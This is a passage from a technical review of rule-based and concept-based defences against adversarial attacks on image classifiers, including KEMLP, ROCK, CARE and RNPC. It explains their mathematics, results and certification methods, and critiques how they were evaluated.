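1. Attack the rules directly. At least one attack should minimise the rule violations that the system measures, and its settings should be chosen by how often it gets a wrong answer accepted. Another should copy the scores of a real image from the wrong class.

2. Use several search methods with restarts. For the ANIMALS network, this would include adding the rule term to APGD-CE and APGD-T. The researchers should keep adding steps until accuracy stops falling, and count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. They should also report what each attack does to the undefended network.

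3. Include a control without the rules. It should have the same extra labels or models as the defence, so that only the rules differ. The networks that Melacci and colleagues trained without rules meet this requirement for training, because they predict all the same labels. For the check, researchers could shuffle the label names in the rules and set a new threshold. If the shuffled rules caught as many attacks, the facts in the original rules would not explain the result.

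4. Report the rejection rate on clean images, and compare defences at the same rate. On ANIMALS, Neural Rejection cost less clean accuracy than the rule check, so it might have stopped more attacks with an equally strict threshold. It also needs an adaptive attack of its own, since MKA's rule term targets a different check.

5. Show accuracy over a range of budgets, up to one at which the defence must fail. With a large enough budget, an attacker can replace an albatross with a real photograph of an ostrich that the system accepts, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it stays high, the attack is too weak. Tramèr found a case of this on MNIST, where Raghuram and colleagues reported that their detector missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks at an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often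 just submit the other digit.

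## Can linked predictors correct one that has been fooled?

A rejection check can only withhold a suspicious answer. Gürel and colleagues designed the Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline (KEMLP) to correct such answers by combining models, so that auxiliary models such as the octagon detector can outvote the main network.

### How KEMLP weighs the evidence

The main model predicts whether a picture shows a stop sign. A permissive model checks for sufficient evidence, such as the word "STOP", and a preventive model checks for necessary evidence, such as an octagon.

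A factor graph links these outputs to the final answer. Each link, or factor, adds its weight to the answers that satisfy its rule. Let o be the final answer, with 1 for "stop" and 0 for "not stop". Let s₀, sᵢ and sⱼ be the outputs of the main, permissive and preventive models. Then

P(o) ∝ exp( b(o) + w₀ · {o = s₀} + Σ wᵢ · {sᵢ ⇒ o} + Σ wⱼ · {o ⇒ sⱼ} )

Each pair of curly brackets equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if false. The w terms are weights, and b(o) is a bias towards one answer. The sign ∝ means that KEMLP scales the two results to add up to 1.

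Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a speed-limit sign, and the main model reports "stop". A text reader finds no "STOP", and an octagon detector finds no octagon. With invented weights and no bias, the totals are:

| Output | Weight | Adds to "stop" | Adds to "not stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model: stop | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Text reader: no "STOP" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Octagon detector: no octagon | 2 | 0 | 2 |
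| Total | | 3.5 | 4 |

KEMLP gives "not stop" a probability of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e³·⁵), or about 62%, and so corrects the main model's error. If the attacker also makes the octagon detector report an octagon, "stop" gains 2 points. The totals are then 5.5 for "stop" and 4 for "not stop", so KEMLP repeats the error, giving "stop" a probability of about 82%.

The text reader makes no difference here. Its rule holds automatically when there is no "STOP", so it adds 2 to both sides. Subtracting one total from the other shows this more clearly. KEMLP answers "stop" when

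b + w₀(2s₀ − 1) + Σ wᵢsᵢ − Σ wⱼ(1 − sⱼ) > 0

where b is the difference between the two biases. This is a weighted vote. A permissive model can only add votes for "stop", and a preventive model can only take them away.

The text reader matters when the attacker makes the main model miss a real stop sign. The vote is then −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, and KEMLP restores the right answer. If the attacker also makes the text unreadable, the vote is −1.5, because finding an octagon adds no votes. Whether the aim is to hide a stop sign or to fake one, an attacker who has fooled the main model has to fool one more model.

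### Learning the weights

Gürel and colleagues choose the weights by maximum likelihood, which means making the true labels of the training examples as probable as possible. They minimise

− Σ log P(o = y)

over those examples, where y is the true label. On clean images this gives almost all the weight to the main model, because it is nearly always right. They therefore take a share β of the training examples and flip the main model's output at random, so that the auxiliary models also receive useful weights.

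The flipped examples leave the auxiliary outputs unchanged, so the learned weights are suited to attacks that fool only the main model. If an attack also affects the auxiliary models, the weights may give them too much influence.

The best value of β also depends on the attack. Gürel and colleagues tried eleven values from 0 to 1 and reported the best results, which used 0.8 for direct norm-bounded attacks, 0.4 for stickers and 0.2 for natural corruptions. A defender who doesn't know the attack in advance cannot choose β this way. Gürel and colleagues also ran all 46 tests with β fixed at 0.5 and reported that KEMLP still performed better than the main models.

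### What the theorems promise

The theorems concern weighted robust accuracy, which averages accuracy on clean and attacked inputs according to how common each is:

A = π_clean · accuracy_clean + π_attacked · accuracy_attacked

Each auxiliary model has a truth rate t, the probability that it votes when it should, and a false rate q, the probability that it votes when it shouldn't. For the octagon detector, t is the share of signs other than stop signs on which it finds no octagon, and q is the share of stop signs on which it misses the octagon.

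The first theorem gives a lower bound on A. In its simplest case, there are n permissive and n preventive models, all with the same t and q on clean and attacked inputs. The main model is always right on clean inputs and always wrong on attacked ones. Gürel and colleagues state the bound as

A ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(t − q)²)

The factor of 2 appears to be a mistake. The inequality in the proof, applied to all 2n auxiliary models, gives 1 − exp(−n(t − q)²). The bound on accuracy still approaches 100% as n grows, but more slowly. With t = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the corrected bound is 30% for n = 1, 84% for n = 5 and 97% for n = 10.

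A second theorem gives a condition that guarantees KEMLP will do better than its main model, whose weighted robust accuracy is A₀:

γ > √( 4/(n + 1) · ln(1/(1 − A₀)) )

γ is the main model's accuracy minus ½, plus the truth rates of the models that should vote, minus the false rates of those that shouldn't, all divided by n + 1. The condition uses the lower of the two labels' values and must hold on both clean and attacked inputs. For n = 1, γ cannot exceed 0.75, so the condition can hold only if A₀ is below about 25%.

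The road-sign system has one permissive and one preventive rule for each type of sign, so n = 1. In the sticker tests, the main models' weighted accuracy was between 45% and 92.5%. The theorem does not guarantee that KEMLP will improve on these models, but KEMLP still can, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### Do the models fail independently?

Both theorems assume that the models make mistakes independently of one another, given the true label and whether the input is clean or attacked. Their results depend heavily on this assumption. Suppose each auxiliary model is wrong on 20% of attacked images. If the mistakes are independent, a majority vote over many models will usually be correct, but if all the models are wrong on the same images, accuracy on attacked images stays at 80% however many models are added.

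The design of the road-sign system makes shared mistakes likely. It has 18 auxiliary models, and 17 of them use the same network architecture as the main model. A program called GrabCut, which separates an object from its background, prepares the images for all 18. If it outlines the sign wrongly, every auxiliary model receives a bad image.

The real system recognises stop signs by their shape, not their text. Only the stop sign is octagonal among the 12 types of sign in the tests, so the researchers treat an octagon as both necessary and sufficient for identifying one. Two separately trained networks, one permissive and one preventive, use the same border pixels. The system handles five other types the same way. For the remaining six, the permissive network uses the contents of the sign, such as its digits or an arrow.

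An attacker can also cause shared mistakes on purpose, because every model receives the same picture. The attacker can search for one perturbation that makes the main model output "stop" and the border detectors output "octagon". A detector's truth rate therefore depends on the attack. If an attack pushes t down to q or below, the bound gives no protection. The theorems also describe average accuracy over a given distribution of attacked inputs, not accuracy under every perturbation within a budget.

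### The road-sign tests

The tests used 3,888 pictures of German road signs, each 32 by 32 pixels. The next table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a main model with ordinary training, alone and inside KEMLP. The budgets ε are measured in pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Test | Main model alone | KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| L∞ attack, ε = 4 | 67.3 | 85.4 |
| L∞ attack, ε = 8 | 43.1 | 71.8 |
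| L∞ attack, ε = 16 | 13.5 | 48.9 |
| L∞ attack, ε = 32 | 3.6 | 26.1 |
| Worst-case fog | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Worst-case snow | 24.5 | 53.2 |
| Worst-case JPEG distortion | 27.0 | 63.4 |
| Worst-case elastic warping | 24.3 | 52.4 |
| Ordinary fog | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary loss of contrast | 57.6 | 72.4 |
| Stickers on stop signs | 5.0 | 87.5 |

Gürel and colleagues call the worst-case distortions "unforeseen" attacks because the defence was not trained on them. Unlike ordinary fog, these distortions come from an attacker searching for the fog or warping that does the most damage.

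KEMLP's largest gain is against stickers, but that test used only 40 pictures of American stop signs. KEMLP recognised 35 of them, while the main model recognised 2. The researchers added the stickers digitally, reusing a published design for attacking the main model. The stickers were not designed to disguise the octagon.

Gürel and colleagues also added KEMLP to networks that had already undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. This training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and KEMLP recovered much of that loss. For a network trained at ε = 16, clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 94.7%, and accuracy under an attack at ε = 8 rose from 71.9% to 85.6%.

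The auxiliary models sometimes override a correct prediction from the main model. When the attacker prepared images at ε = 32 on a substitute for the main model, KEMLP lowered the same network's accuracy from 73.2% to 70.5%.

### What did the white-box attacker attack?

Gürel and colleagues report robustness in "whitebox and blackbox settings", but their white-box attacker had access only to the main model. The appendix calls this a "white-box sensor attack". Some parts of the pipeline are not differentiable, so they could not use the standard method of tracing how each pixel affects the final answer. Instead, they computed the attack on the main model and then gave the altered images to the whole pipeline, which means the white-box test was not adaptive.

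At ε = 8, KEMLP with the ordinary main model scored 71.8%, the same as a single network adversarially trained at that budget. But the attack on KEMLP targeted only one of its 19 models, while the attack on the single network targeted the entire system.

Even so, KEMLP's accuracy fell to 26.1% at ε = 32. At that budget the main model was nearly always wrong, so the auxiliary models often failed to outvote it. A perturbation aimed at one model apparently also harmed the others.

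The researchers attacked the complete pipeline only through a substitute, a single network trained on the training images with KEMLP's answers as labels. KEMLP scored 76.2% at ε = 8, higher than under the direct attack on its main model, although the two tests used different values of β.

The substitute probably contained little information about the rules. KEMLP labels about 98% of clean test images correctly, so its labels for the training images were probably close to the true ones. The substitute also had the main model's architecture, so it may have been nearly an ordinary copy of that model. Its images did often fool the main model, whose accuracy fell to 60.5%.

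No published test of KEMLP covers an attacker who aims one perturbation at all its models. Such an attacker would have to get around GrabCut, perhaps by keeping its outline of the sign fixed while altering the image. The adaptive attack on SCEME, the context check for object detectors, had a similar double task and usually succeeded. KEMLP's results should therefore count as evidence of robustness only against an attacker who ignores the auxiliary models.

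### Recognising objects by their parts

A related approach identifies an object's parts and infers the object from them. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called ROCK. A network first labels each region of the image as, for example, a bird's head, a cat's leg or background. A second stage checks which parts touch each other, using rules such as "a bird's torso is connected to its head and legs".

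Each category c receives a score:

score(c) = Σ Nᵣ · mᵣ · Pᵣ / Σ Nᵣ

For each rule r, mᵣ is 1 if the two parts touch and 0 otherwise. Pᵣ is the network's confidence summed over the area of those parts, and Nᵣ is how many times that link appears in the training images. If a head joins a torso in 900 images and a wing joins it in 100, the first link counts nine times as much. ROCK chooses the category with the highest score.

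Unlike KEMLP, ROCK was tested against attacks tailored to its design, five in all. Three tried to change the part labels, one to those of another image, one to background and one to random labels. A fourth pushed the labels away from the correct ones without targeting specific new ones. The fifth skipped the check for touching parts, which is not differentiable, and attacked the rest of the score.

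Li, Wang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, using the most effective of these five methods to guide its gradient-based attacks. On Pascal-Part-C, which has ten categories, ROCK's accuracy was 23.3% at an L∞ budget of 1/255, compared with 3.9% for the best of three ordinary networks. At 2/255, ROCK's accuracy fell to 5.7%. On PartImageNet-C, which has 125 categories, ROCK scored 28.7% at 0.5/255 and the best ordinary network scored 22.2%.

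Adversarial training made ROCK and the ordinary networks much more robust and narrowed the difference between them. With the strongest training method and a perturbation limit of 8/255, ROCK scored 31.7% on Pascal-Part-C and 17.3% on PartImageNet-C, compared with 28.8% and 14.2% for a larger ordinary network.

Part labels can help without written rules. Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, feed the predicted parts into a tiny classifier that learns how their positions and sizes relate to the object. The model is differentiable, so standard attacks can target all of it. It has 26.7 million parameters, compared with 25.6 million for the ordinary network, so its extra size is unlikely to explain much of the difference in robustness.

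With standard adversarial training at a budget of 8/255 on Part-ImageNet, the part model scored 39.2% under AutoAttack, close to the ordinary network's 37.7%, but its clean accuracy was 86.5% compared with 74.7%. When the researchers tuned both models to score about 91% on clean images, the part model scored 24.1% under attack and the ordinary network 7.7%. How much robustness the part model adds therefore depends on how much the designer gives up for clean accuracy.

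Sitawarin and colleagues also found that successful attacks usually left the outlines of the parts intact and changed only their labels. Such attacks can evade rules about which parts touch. If an attack relabels a dog's head and torso as a cat's, the two parts still touch, so the picture satisfies the rule for cats.

Labelling parts takes a lot of work, which long confined these tests to small collections. For *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled the parts in 100 images for each of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on this. A network trained on these labels then estimated the parts in the remaining images.

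The MPM classifier learns to predict parts during training through small extra layers, which the designers remove before use. The finished model is the same size as the ordinary network and applies no rules. Under AutoAttack, it scored 39.1% at an L∞ budget of 4/255, compared with 38.1% for the same network trained the same way without part labels. Against an L2 attack, the scores were 24.3% and 21.6%.

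These gains are small but larger than the reported 0.5-point margin of error. Part labels added an average of 1.5 points across four attack settings. Training improvements unrelated to parts added 2.2 points over the best earlier network.

The estimated labels were essential. When Li, Liu and colleagues trained MPM with only the hand-made part labels, accuracy under the L∞ attack fell to 33.0%, five points below the network that used no part labels. They suspect that MPM overfitted the small labelled set.

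### Rules, labels or extra models?

KEMLP's tests do not show how much its rules contribute. Gürel and colleagues compared KEMLP with seven versions of its main model, none of which had the 18 auxiliary models or the GrabCut preparation. That preparation may account for part of the gain, because the border detectors receive no input from the inside of a sign, where an attacker might put most of a sticker.

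A fairer control would give the same 19 outputs to an ordinary classifier without the rules. KEMLP's weighted vote has the form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that could learn from labelled examples that an octagonal border is evidence for a stop sign. With the rules, KEMLP does not have to learn which outputs matter for each sign, or whether each counts for or against it. The rules also provide training labels for the auxiliary models without extra annotation, because a picture labelled as a stop sign can automatically be labelled as having an octagonal border.

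The ROCK study comes closer to separating these effects. The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four versions under the adaptive attacks. All the part-based versions use the same labels.

| Version | Pascal-Part-C, clean | Pascal-Part-C, ε = 1/255 | PartImageNet-C, clean | PartImageNet-C, ε = 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for whole objects | 82.2 | 14.4 | 66.0 | 24.9 |
| Labels for parts, no rules | 84.8 | 19.4 | 69.8 | 27.9 |
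| Parts and rules, equal weights | 81.1 | 27.5 | 66.5 | 30.9 |
| Parts and weighted rules | 80.7 | 28.2 | 66.7 | 31.3 |

Part labels add 5.0 points of accuracy under attack on Pascal-Part-C and 3.0 on PartImageNet-C. The weighted rules add another 8.8 and 3.4 points, but they lower clean accuracy by 4.1 and 3.1 points. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy falls because the network did not use the rules in training.

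People may not have to write these rules. In another test, a program divided objects into parts without human labels, and the researchers accepted any link that appeared in at least 90% of a category's images. They kept the 45 categories where the parts looked reasonable. At ε = 0.5/255, this version scored 35.0%, compared with 37.6% for ROCK with human part labels and rules, and 30.0% for the best ordinary network. Its clean accuracy was the lowest, at 61.0%.

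Part of the measured gain from the rules may come from how ROCK was tested. Gradient-based attacks cannot compute gradients through the check for touching parts, and the version without rules has no such step. Li, Liu and colleagues warn that this could make ROCK look more robust than it is. Their lead author also led the work on ROCK.

Attacks that only query the system avoid this obstacle, and ROCK did better than ordinary networks against all three that its designers tried. But these attacks were much weaker than the adaptive ones. On Pascal-Part-C at ε = 2/255, ROCK's accuracy was 46.1% under the query attack RayS and 8.6% under the best of the five adaptive attacks. The published query tests also omit the version of ROCK with parts but no rules, so they do not measure how much of ROCK's advantage comes from the rules.

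## What protection can be proved?

A defence may survive an attack only because the attack was weak, and this may be true of ROCK. A certificate rules this out for a particular input, because the proof covers every change within the stated budget, including changes made by attacks not yet invented.

Attacks give an upper bound on a system's robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly, and researchers fool it on 40 of them and prove that 35 of the others are safe. Its accuracy on these images under the worst possible attack is then between 35% and 60%. A better attack could lower the upper bound, and a better proof could raise the lower one.

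A certificate proves that a classifier's answer stays the same under attacks up to a certain size, but that answer can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the answer is right and the proof covers the whole attack budget. KEMLP's theorems offer a weaker guarantee because they concern average accuracy.

### Certifying a classifier by adding noise

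Nobody can check every permitted change to a photograph one by one. Randomised smoothing avoids the need to do so by running the classifier on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and returning the most common answer. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change each answer's share of the vote by much.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the leading class wins a share p_A of the copies, and the runner-up wins p_B. No change smaller than R in the L2 norm can then alter the answer, where

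R = σ/2 · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64.

The program estimates the shares from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, usually 99.9%. The sample size also limits R. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, the true share could be as low as 99.93%, which keeps R below about 3.2σ. Certified accuracy drops to zero beyond that distance, even if no attack works there. More noise raises the limit but makes the image harder to recognise.

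The proof does not depend on how the classifier works internally, so it applies equally to a single network and to a pipeline that contains rules.

### Carrying the bounds through the rules

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) certify a two-stage "sensing-reasoning pipeline". It has a separate recogniser for each class and property, and a Markov logic network that combines their outputs. The network gives each logical rule a weight w and scores every "possible world", meaning every way of making the statements about the picture true or false. A world's score is multiplied by e^w for each rule it satisfies. KEMLP's factor graph works in a similar way.

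The first stage bounds each recogniser separately. If a smoothed recogniser has an average output g on the clean image, then for any change of up to C in the L2 norm its output stays between

Φ( Φ⁻¹(g) − C/σ ) and Φ( Φ⁻¹(g) + C/σ )

With g = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and C = 0.25, the output stays between 0.78 and 0.96.

The second stage looks for the lowest probability that the Markov logic network could assign to the right answer while every recogniser's output stays within its range. In an invented example, an attacker can push the stop-sign recogniser's output down to 0.3 on a real stop sign, but the text reader's no lower than 0.9. The rule that the word "STOP" implies a stop sign has weight 3, and e³ is about 20.09.

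| Stop sign? | Word "STOP"? | Rule | Score of this world |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | satisfied | 0.3 × 0.9 × 20.09 = 5.42 |
| yes | no | satisfied | 0.3 × 0.1 × 20.09 = 0.60 |
| no | yes | broken | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| no | no | satisfied | 0.7 × 0.1 × 20.09 = 1.41 |

The two worlds with a stop sign account for 6.03 of the 8.06 total, so the pipeline still gives "stop sign" a probability of at least 75%. The stop-sign recogniser alone would have failed. But if the attacker could also lower the text reader's output to 0.3, the guaranteed probability would fall to 37%, and there would be no certificate.

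### Why the calculation is hard

With n recognisers there are up to 2ⁿ possible worlds, or about 34 million for n = 25. Yang and colleagues proved that checking robustness for such a network is #P-hard in general. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

Their proof shows that a fast robustness test would also solve the counting problem. Let Z₁ be the total score of the worlds in which the answer is true, and Z₀ the total for the rest. Now add an adjustable weight β in favour of the answer, so that its probability becomes

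e^β Z₁ / ( Z₀ + e^β Z₁ )

This probability is most sensitive to β when the two sides balance, at e^β = Z₀/Z₁. Someone with a fast robustness test could find that point by trying different values of β, and so learn the ratio Z₀/Z₁, which is hard to compute.

Their algorithm therefore assumes that a program can compute the totals exactly, and looks for the worst combination of outputs. The logarithm of the answer's probability is ln Z₁ − ln Z₂, where Z₂ is the total over all worlds. Bounding the two terms separately gives a loose result, because it lets the attacker use different outputs in each. To tighten the bound, the algorithm adds λᵢεᵢ to both terms for each recogniser i, where εᵢ is the change in its output. These additions cancel when the two terms use the same outputs. Every choice of the λs gives a valid bound, so the algorithm tries many and keeps the tightest. If each λ is at least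 0 or at most −1, the extremes lie at the ends of each recogniser's range, and the algorithm has to check only those. With 25 recognisers, certifying one image took 5.39 seconds.

### What the pipeline could certify

One test used the same 12 types of German road sign as KEMLP. It had 12 recognisers for the signs and 13 for properties such as an octagonal border. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, and each entry is for the best of three noise levels.

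| L2 budget | Smoothing without rules | Sensing-reasoning pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8 | 96.0 |
| 0.25 | 88.4 | 91.0 |
| 0.50 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| 1.00 | 61.7 | 62.5 |

The gain shrinks from 5.2 points to 0.8 as the attacker's budget grows. This fits the example with the text reader, since a larger budget lets the attacker disturb more recognisers at once.

Some other published figures are much more striking and harder to explain. With σ = 0.12 and a budget of 1.00, smoothing alone certifies no images and the pipeline certifies 24.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute the zero to the loose statistical test in ordinary smoothing. But their own bound is also extremely loose at these settings, since it allows a recogniser's output to fall from 0.999 to less than one in ten million. If every recogniser's output can change that much, the attacker can reverse all the evidence, and the rules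 have no reliable input. The 24.2% would make sense if the certificate assumed that the attacker could not affect some recognisers.

A second test used 4,810 news articles about nine companies' shares. Three language models extracted the price, the percentage change and whether the price had risen. The rules linked these by arithmetic, requiring the change to equal the difference between two days' prices divided by the earlier price. Because there was no good way to certify the language models, the researchers assumed a limit on how far an attack could shift their outputs. At a limit of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 94.7% to 100% with the rules, and at 0.9 it rose from 38.4% to 58.8%. These figures apply only to the reasoning stage, so they don't show how many words an attacker could change before a model's output moved by 0.5.

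### Certifying the whole pipeline at once

Bounding each recogniser separately can overestimate the attacker, because there may be no single altered image that pushes all of them to their worst values at once. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by smoothing the complete pipeline. It makes noisy copies of the image, runs the recognisers and the reasoning on each copy, and counts the final answers.

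They also replace the exact calculation over possible worlds with a fast approximation, a graph network in which each node is a recogniser's output and an edge connects outputs that occur in the same rule. Training alternates between fitting this network to the Markov logic network and adjusting the weights of the rules, and it also uses the true labels to guide the graph network. The running time grows in proportion to the number of rules, not exponentially with the number of recognisers. The approximation does not weaken the certificate, because the certificate covers the program that runs, even if that program follows the rules only loosely.

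The largest test used AwA2, a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. CARE has one network for the animals and one for each of 85 properties such as "furry", and it also predicts 28 broader groups such as "big cat". It uses 1,590 rules. The property labels come from a table that lists them by species, so nobody had to label each picture. The next table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, for 500 test images with heavy noise (σ = 1.00).

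| System | No change | L2 budget 1.0 | L2 budget 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, trained on noisy images | 59.6 | 40.8 | 22.8 |
| SWEEN, a weighted ensemble | 62.2 | 41.8 | 26.8 |
| MultiTask, one network that also predicts the properties | 51.6 | 45.0 | 34.0 |
| Consistency, which trains for stable answers under noise | 54.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| CARE | 87.0 | 78.2 | 61.8 |

CARE already leads Consistency by 33 points when there is no attack. Of the images that each system gets right then, CARE certifies 71% up to a budget of 2.0, and Consistency certifies 67%. Most of CARE's gain at 2.0 therefore comes from recognising more animals through the noise, and only a little from keeping those answers correct as the attack budget grows.

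The MultiTask result suggests that extra labels alone don't explain the improvement, and the SWEEN result suggests the same for extra networks. But neither system has both extra labels and extra networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

The gains on the other datasets vary widely. Word50 has pictures of 50 five-letter words, and its rules specify which letter is in each position. Its certified accuracy for whole words rose from 24.8% to 73.6% at an L2 budget of 0.5. For PDF malware, certified accuracy rose from 22.6% to 54.5% when the attacker could change up to seven features. On road signs it rose only from 83.3% to 84.4% at an L2 budget of 0.4, although the high starting accuracy left less room for improvement.

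Kang and colleagues continued this line of work in 2024 with COLEP, which combines reasoning with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels large enough to include the right one with a chosen probability. COLEP reasons with a circuit of sums and products. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, consider this use of such circuits inefficient because a separate function must first compute a value for every combination of properties and labels.

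### When the answer depends only on the concepts

COLEP, CARE and the sensing-reasoning pipeline all start from a network that names the object and then correct it. A neural probabilistic circuit, or NPC, has no such network. One part predicts concepts, such as a sign's colour and shape, and a probabilistic circuit then works out the class from those concepts alone. If a stands for a complete combination of concepts, the probability of class y for image x is

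P(y | x) = Σ P(a | x) · P(y | a)

summed over all combinations. The circuit learns P(y | a) from labelled data instead of taking it from written rules.

Chen and Zhao prove a bound on how far an attack can change this answer. They measure the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and ranges from 0 to 1. If the concepts are independent given the image, the distance for the answer is at most the sum of the distances for the individual concepts. For example, if an attack can shift each of four concepts by at most 0.05, it can shift the answer by at most 0.20. The bound does not depend on the circuit, because P(y | a) stays fixed during an attack and averaging over it cannot increase the distance.

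Chen and Zhao's conclusion that the circuit is "free for robustness" is true only in a narrow sense, because the same argument holds for any fixed table of probabilities, including a wrong one. The bound describes an average over images, so it does not certify an individual image. To apply it, someone would first have to prove how far an attack can shift each concept.

### How many wrong concepts can a system tolerate?

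The robust version of the model, RNPC, uses the same trained parts but treats nearly correct combinations of concepts as correct. It relies on classes being far enough apart. The distance between two combinations is the number of concepts in which they differ, and d_min is the smallest distance between any two combinations that occur in the data and belong to different classes. RNPC gives each class a neighbourhood of radius

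r = ⌊ (d_min − 1) / 2 ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If d_min is 3, then r = 1. A combination with one wrong concept is 1 step from its true class and at least 2 from any other, so RNPC can assign it correctly. If d_min is 2, then r = 0, because a combination with one wrong concept may lie halfway between two classes. Tolerating two wrong concepts takes a d_min of 5.

One of Chen and Zhao's tests, MNIST-Add3, has images of three handwritten digits, and the task is to give their sum. The researchers allowed only ten combinations:

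637, 968, 024, 305, 551, 743, 276, 412, 190, 889

Any two permitted combinations differ in all three places. If an attacker makes the network read 637 as 737, the nearest permitted combination is still 637, and RNPC can give the right sum, 16. If the attacker makes it read 747 instead, the nearest is 743, and RNPC favours 14.

RNPC does this with probabilities. It adds up the probability of every combination in a class's neighbourhood, and uses the total as the weight of that class:

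score(y) = Σ P(a in the neighbourhood of class c | x) · Σ P(y | a)

The first sum runs over all classes c, and the second over the combinations that normally belong to c. An attack that only moves probability within one neighbourhood therefore has almost no effect.

The protection on MNIST-Add3 comes from the short list of permitted combinations, not from the rule for adding digits. If all 1,000 three-digit combinations could occur, changing any digit would change the sum, d_min would be 1, and RNPC couldn't correct any errors. Real road signs have the same problem: the full German collection has a d_min of 1 with the four concepts of colour, shape, symbol and text. To raise it to 3, Chen and Zhao used a subset of the signs and merged them into four classes, one of which contains all the speed limits from 20 to 120. The resulting system tolerates a wrong concept but can't identify which of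 those speed limits a sign shows.

Listing the same concept twice increases the distance d_min only nominally, because an attacker who fools the recogniser for that concept makes both copies wrong. Adding new concepts also increases the distance and supplies real evidence, but it requires more labelling.

### How RNPC performed

Chen and Zhao attacked the models with full access to the concept recogniser. MNIST-Add5 has five digits per image, a d_min of 5 and a radius of 2. When they attacked one digit with an L∞ budget of 0.11 (on pixel values from 0 to 1), NPC's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. When they attacked two digits, RNPC was up to 37 points more accurate than the best other model. On MNIST-Add3, which has a radius of 1, RNPC's lead reached 45 points when they attacked one digit. The lead tended to shrink once the number of attacked digits exceeded the radius,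 as the distance argument implies.

RNPC had almost no advantage over NPC on the two other datasets. On synthetic faces with eight concepts, both were robust. On the merged road signs, both lost their advantage over other concept-based models as the attack budget grew. Attacking one concept in the road-sign dataset also damaged others, probably because the network had learned to use them together. For example, diamond-shaped signs in this dataset are always white, so the network may judge the colour partly by the shape. A radius of 1 does not help if an attack on the colour also changes the predicted shape. Training the recogniser on adversarial examples that targeted one concept at a time reduced this effect and made both models more robust.

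RNPC lost almost no accuracy on clean images in these tests. It scored 99.49% on the merged road signs, compared with 99.57% for NPC, and was slightly more accurate than NPC on both digit datasets. It also ran faster, because it evaluates only the combinations that occur in the data. The loss of accuracy could be larger for classes that are harder to separate.

A larger radius is not always safer. With r set to 5 on MNIST-Add5, every neighbourhood contained every combination, so the output no longer depended on the image and no attack could change it. Accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack. Three of the ten permitted combinations add up to 26, so the model probably output 26 for every image.

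A further theorem compares the bounds for the two models, assuming a recogniser with enough built-in randomness that no permitted change can multiply the probability of an output by more than e^ε. With K concepts, RNPC's answer shifts by at most e^(Kε) − 1 in total variation distance, while NPC's bound is larger by a factor of half the number of possible combinations. The accompanying experiment used ε = 0.5, which gives RNPC a bound of about 3.5 with three concepts. Total variation distance can never exceed 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing at that setting. A smaller upper bound also does not in itself prove that RNPC is the more robust model.

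### What an attack on the final answer could do

The stated threat model covers only attacks that make concepts wrong. All the reported attacks follow it, and none targets the final class.

The difference matters because these attacks accept any wrong digit. If an attack makes the model misread the first two digits of 637 at random, there are 81 possible results, and only 9 of them lie in another class's neighbourhood. An attacker who wants a wrong sum would aim for one of those nine, such as 747. RNPC's score changes smoothly with the concept probabilities, so the attacker could search for such an image with standard methods. The published accuracy with two or more digits under attack may therefore be too high. Below the radius, the distance argument still applies, provided that the attack leaves the other concepts correct.

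A certificate for the concepts would supply that missing condition. Suppose smoothing proved that an attacker within the budget could change at most r of an image's concepts. If the system identified the concepts correctly in the clean image, choosing the nearest permitted combination would then always give the right class.

*MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) proves a similar guarantee for multi-label classifiers, without using rules. Its smoothed classifier always reports k labels, and the certificate guarantees that at least a certain number of the true labels stay among them. On PASCAL VOC 2007, with k = 3 and an L2 budget of 0.5, it guaranteed that at least 66.4% of the true labels were reported, compared with 51.6% for an earlier method adapted to the task. It also guaranteed that at least 31.3% of the reported labels were true, a figure that is low partly because many of these images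 have fewer than three true labels. An attacker may therefore still be able to add the false labels needed to make a wrong answer pass a rule check.

### Publishing the rules

Every proof here depends on some evidence that the attacker cannot change. In the stop-sign example, this evidence came from the text reader, and in RNPC it comes from all but r of the concepts. Rules can use this evidence to support the answer, but they cannot replace it. An attacker who controls every concept can again produce a false cat that satisfies the rules.

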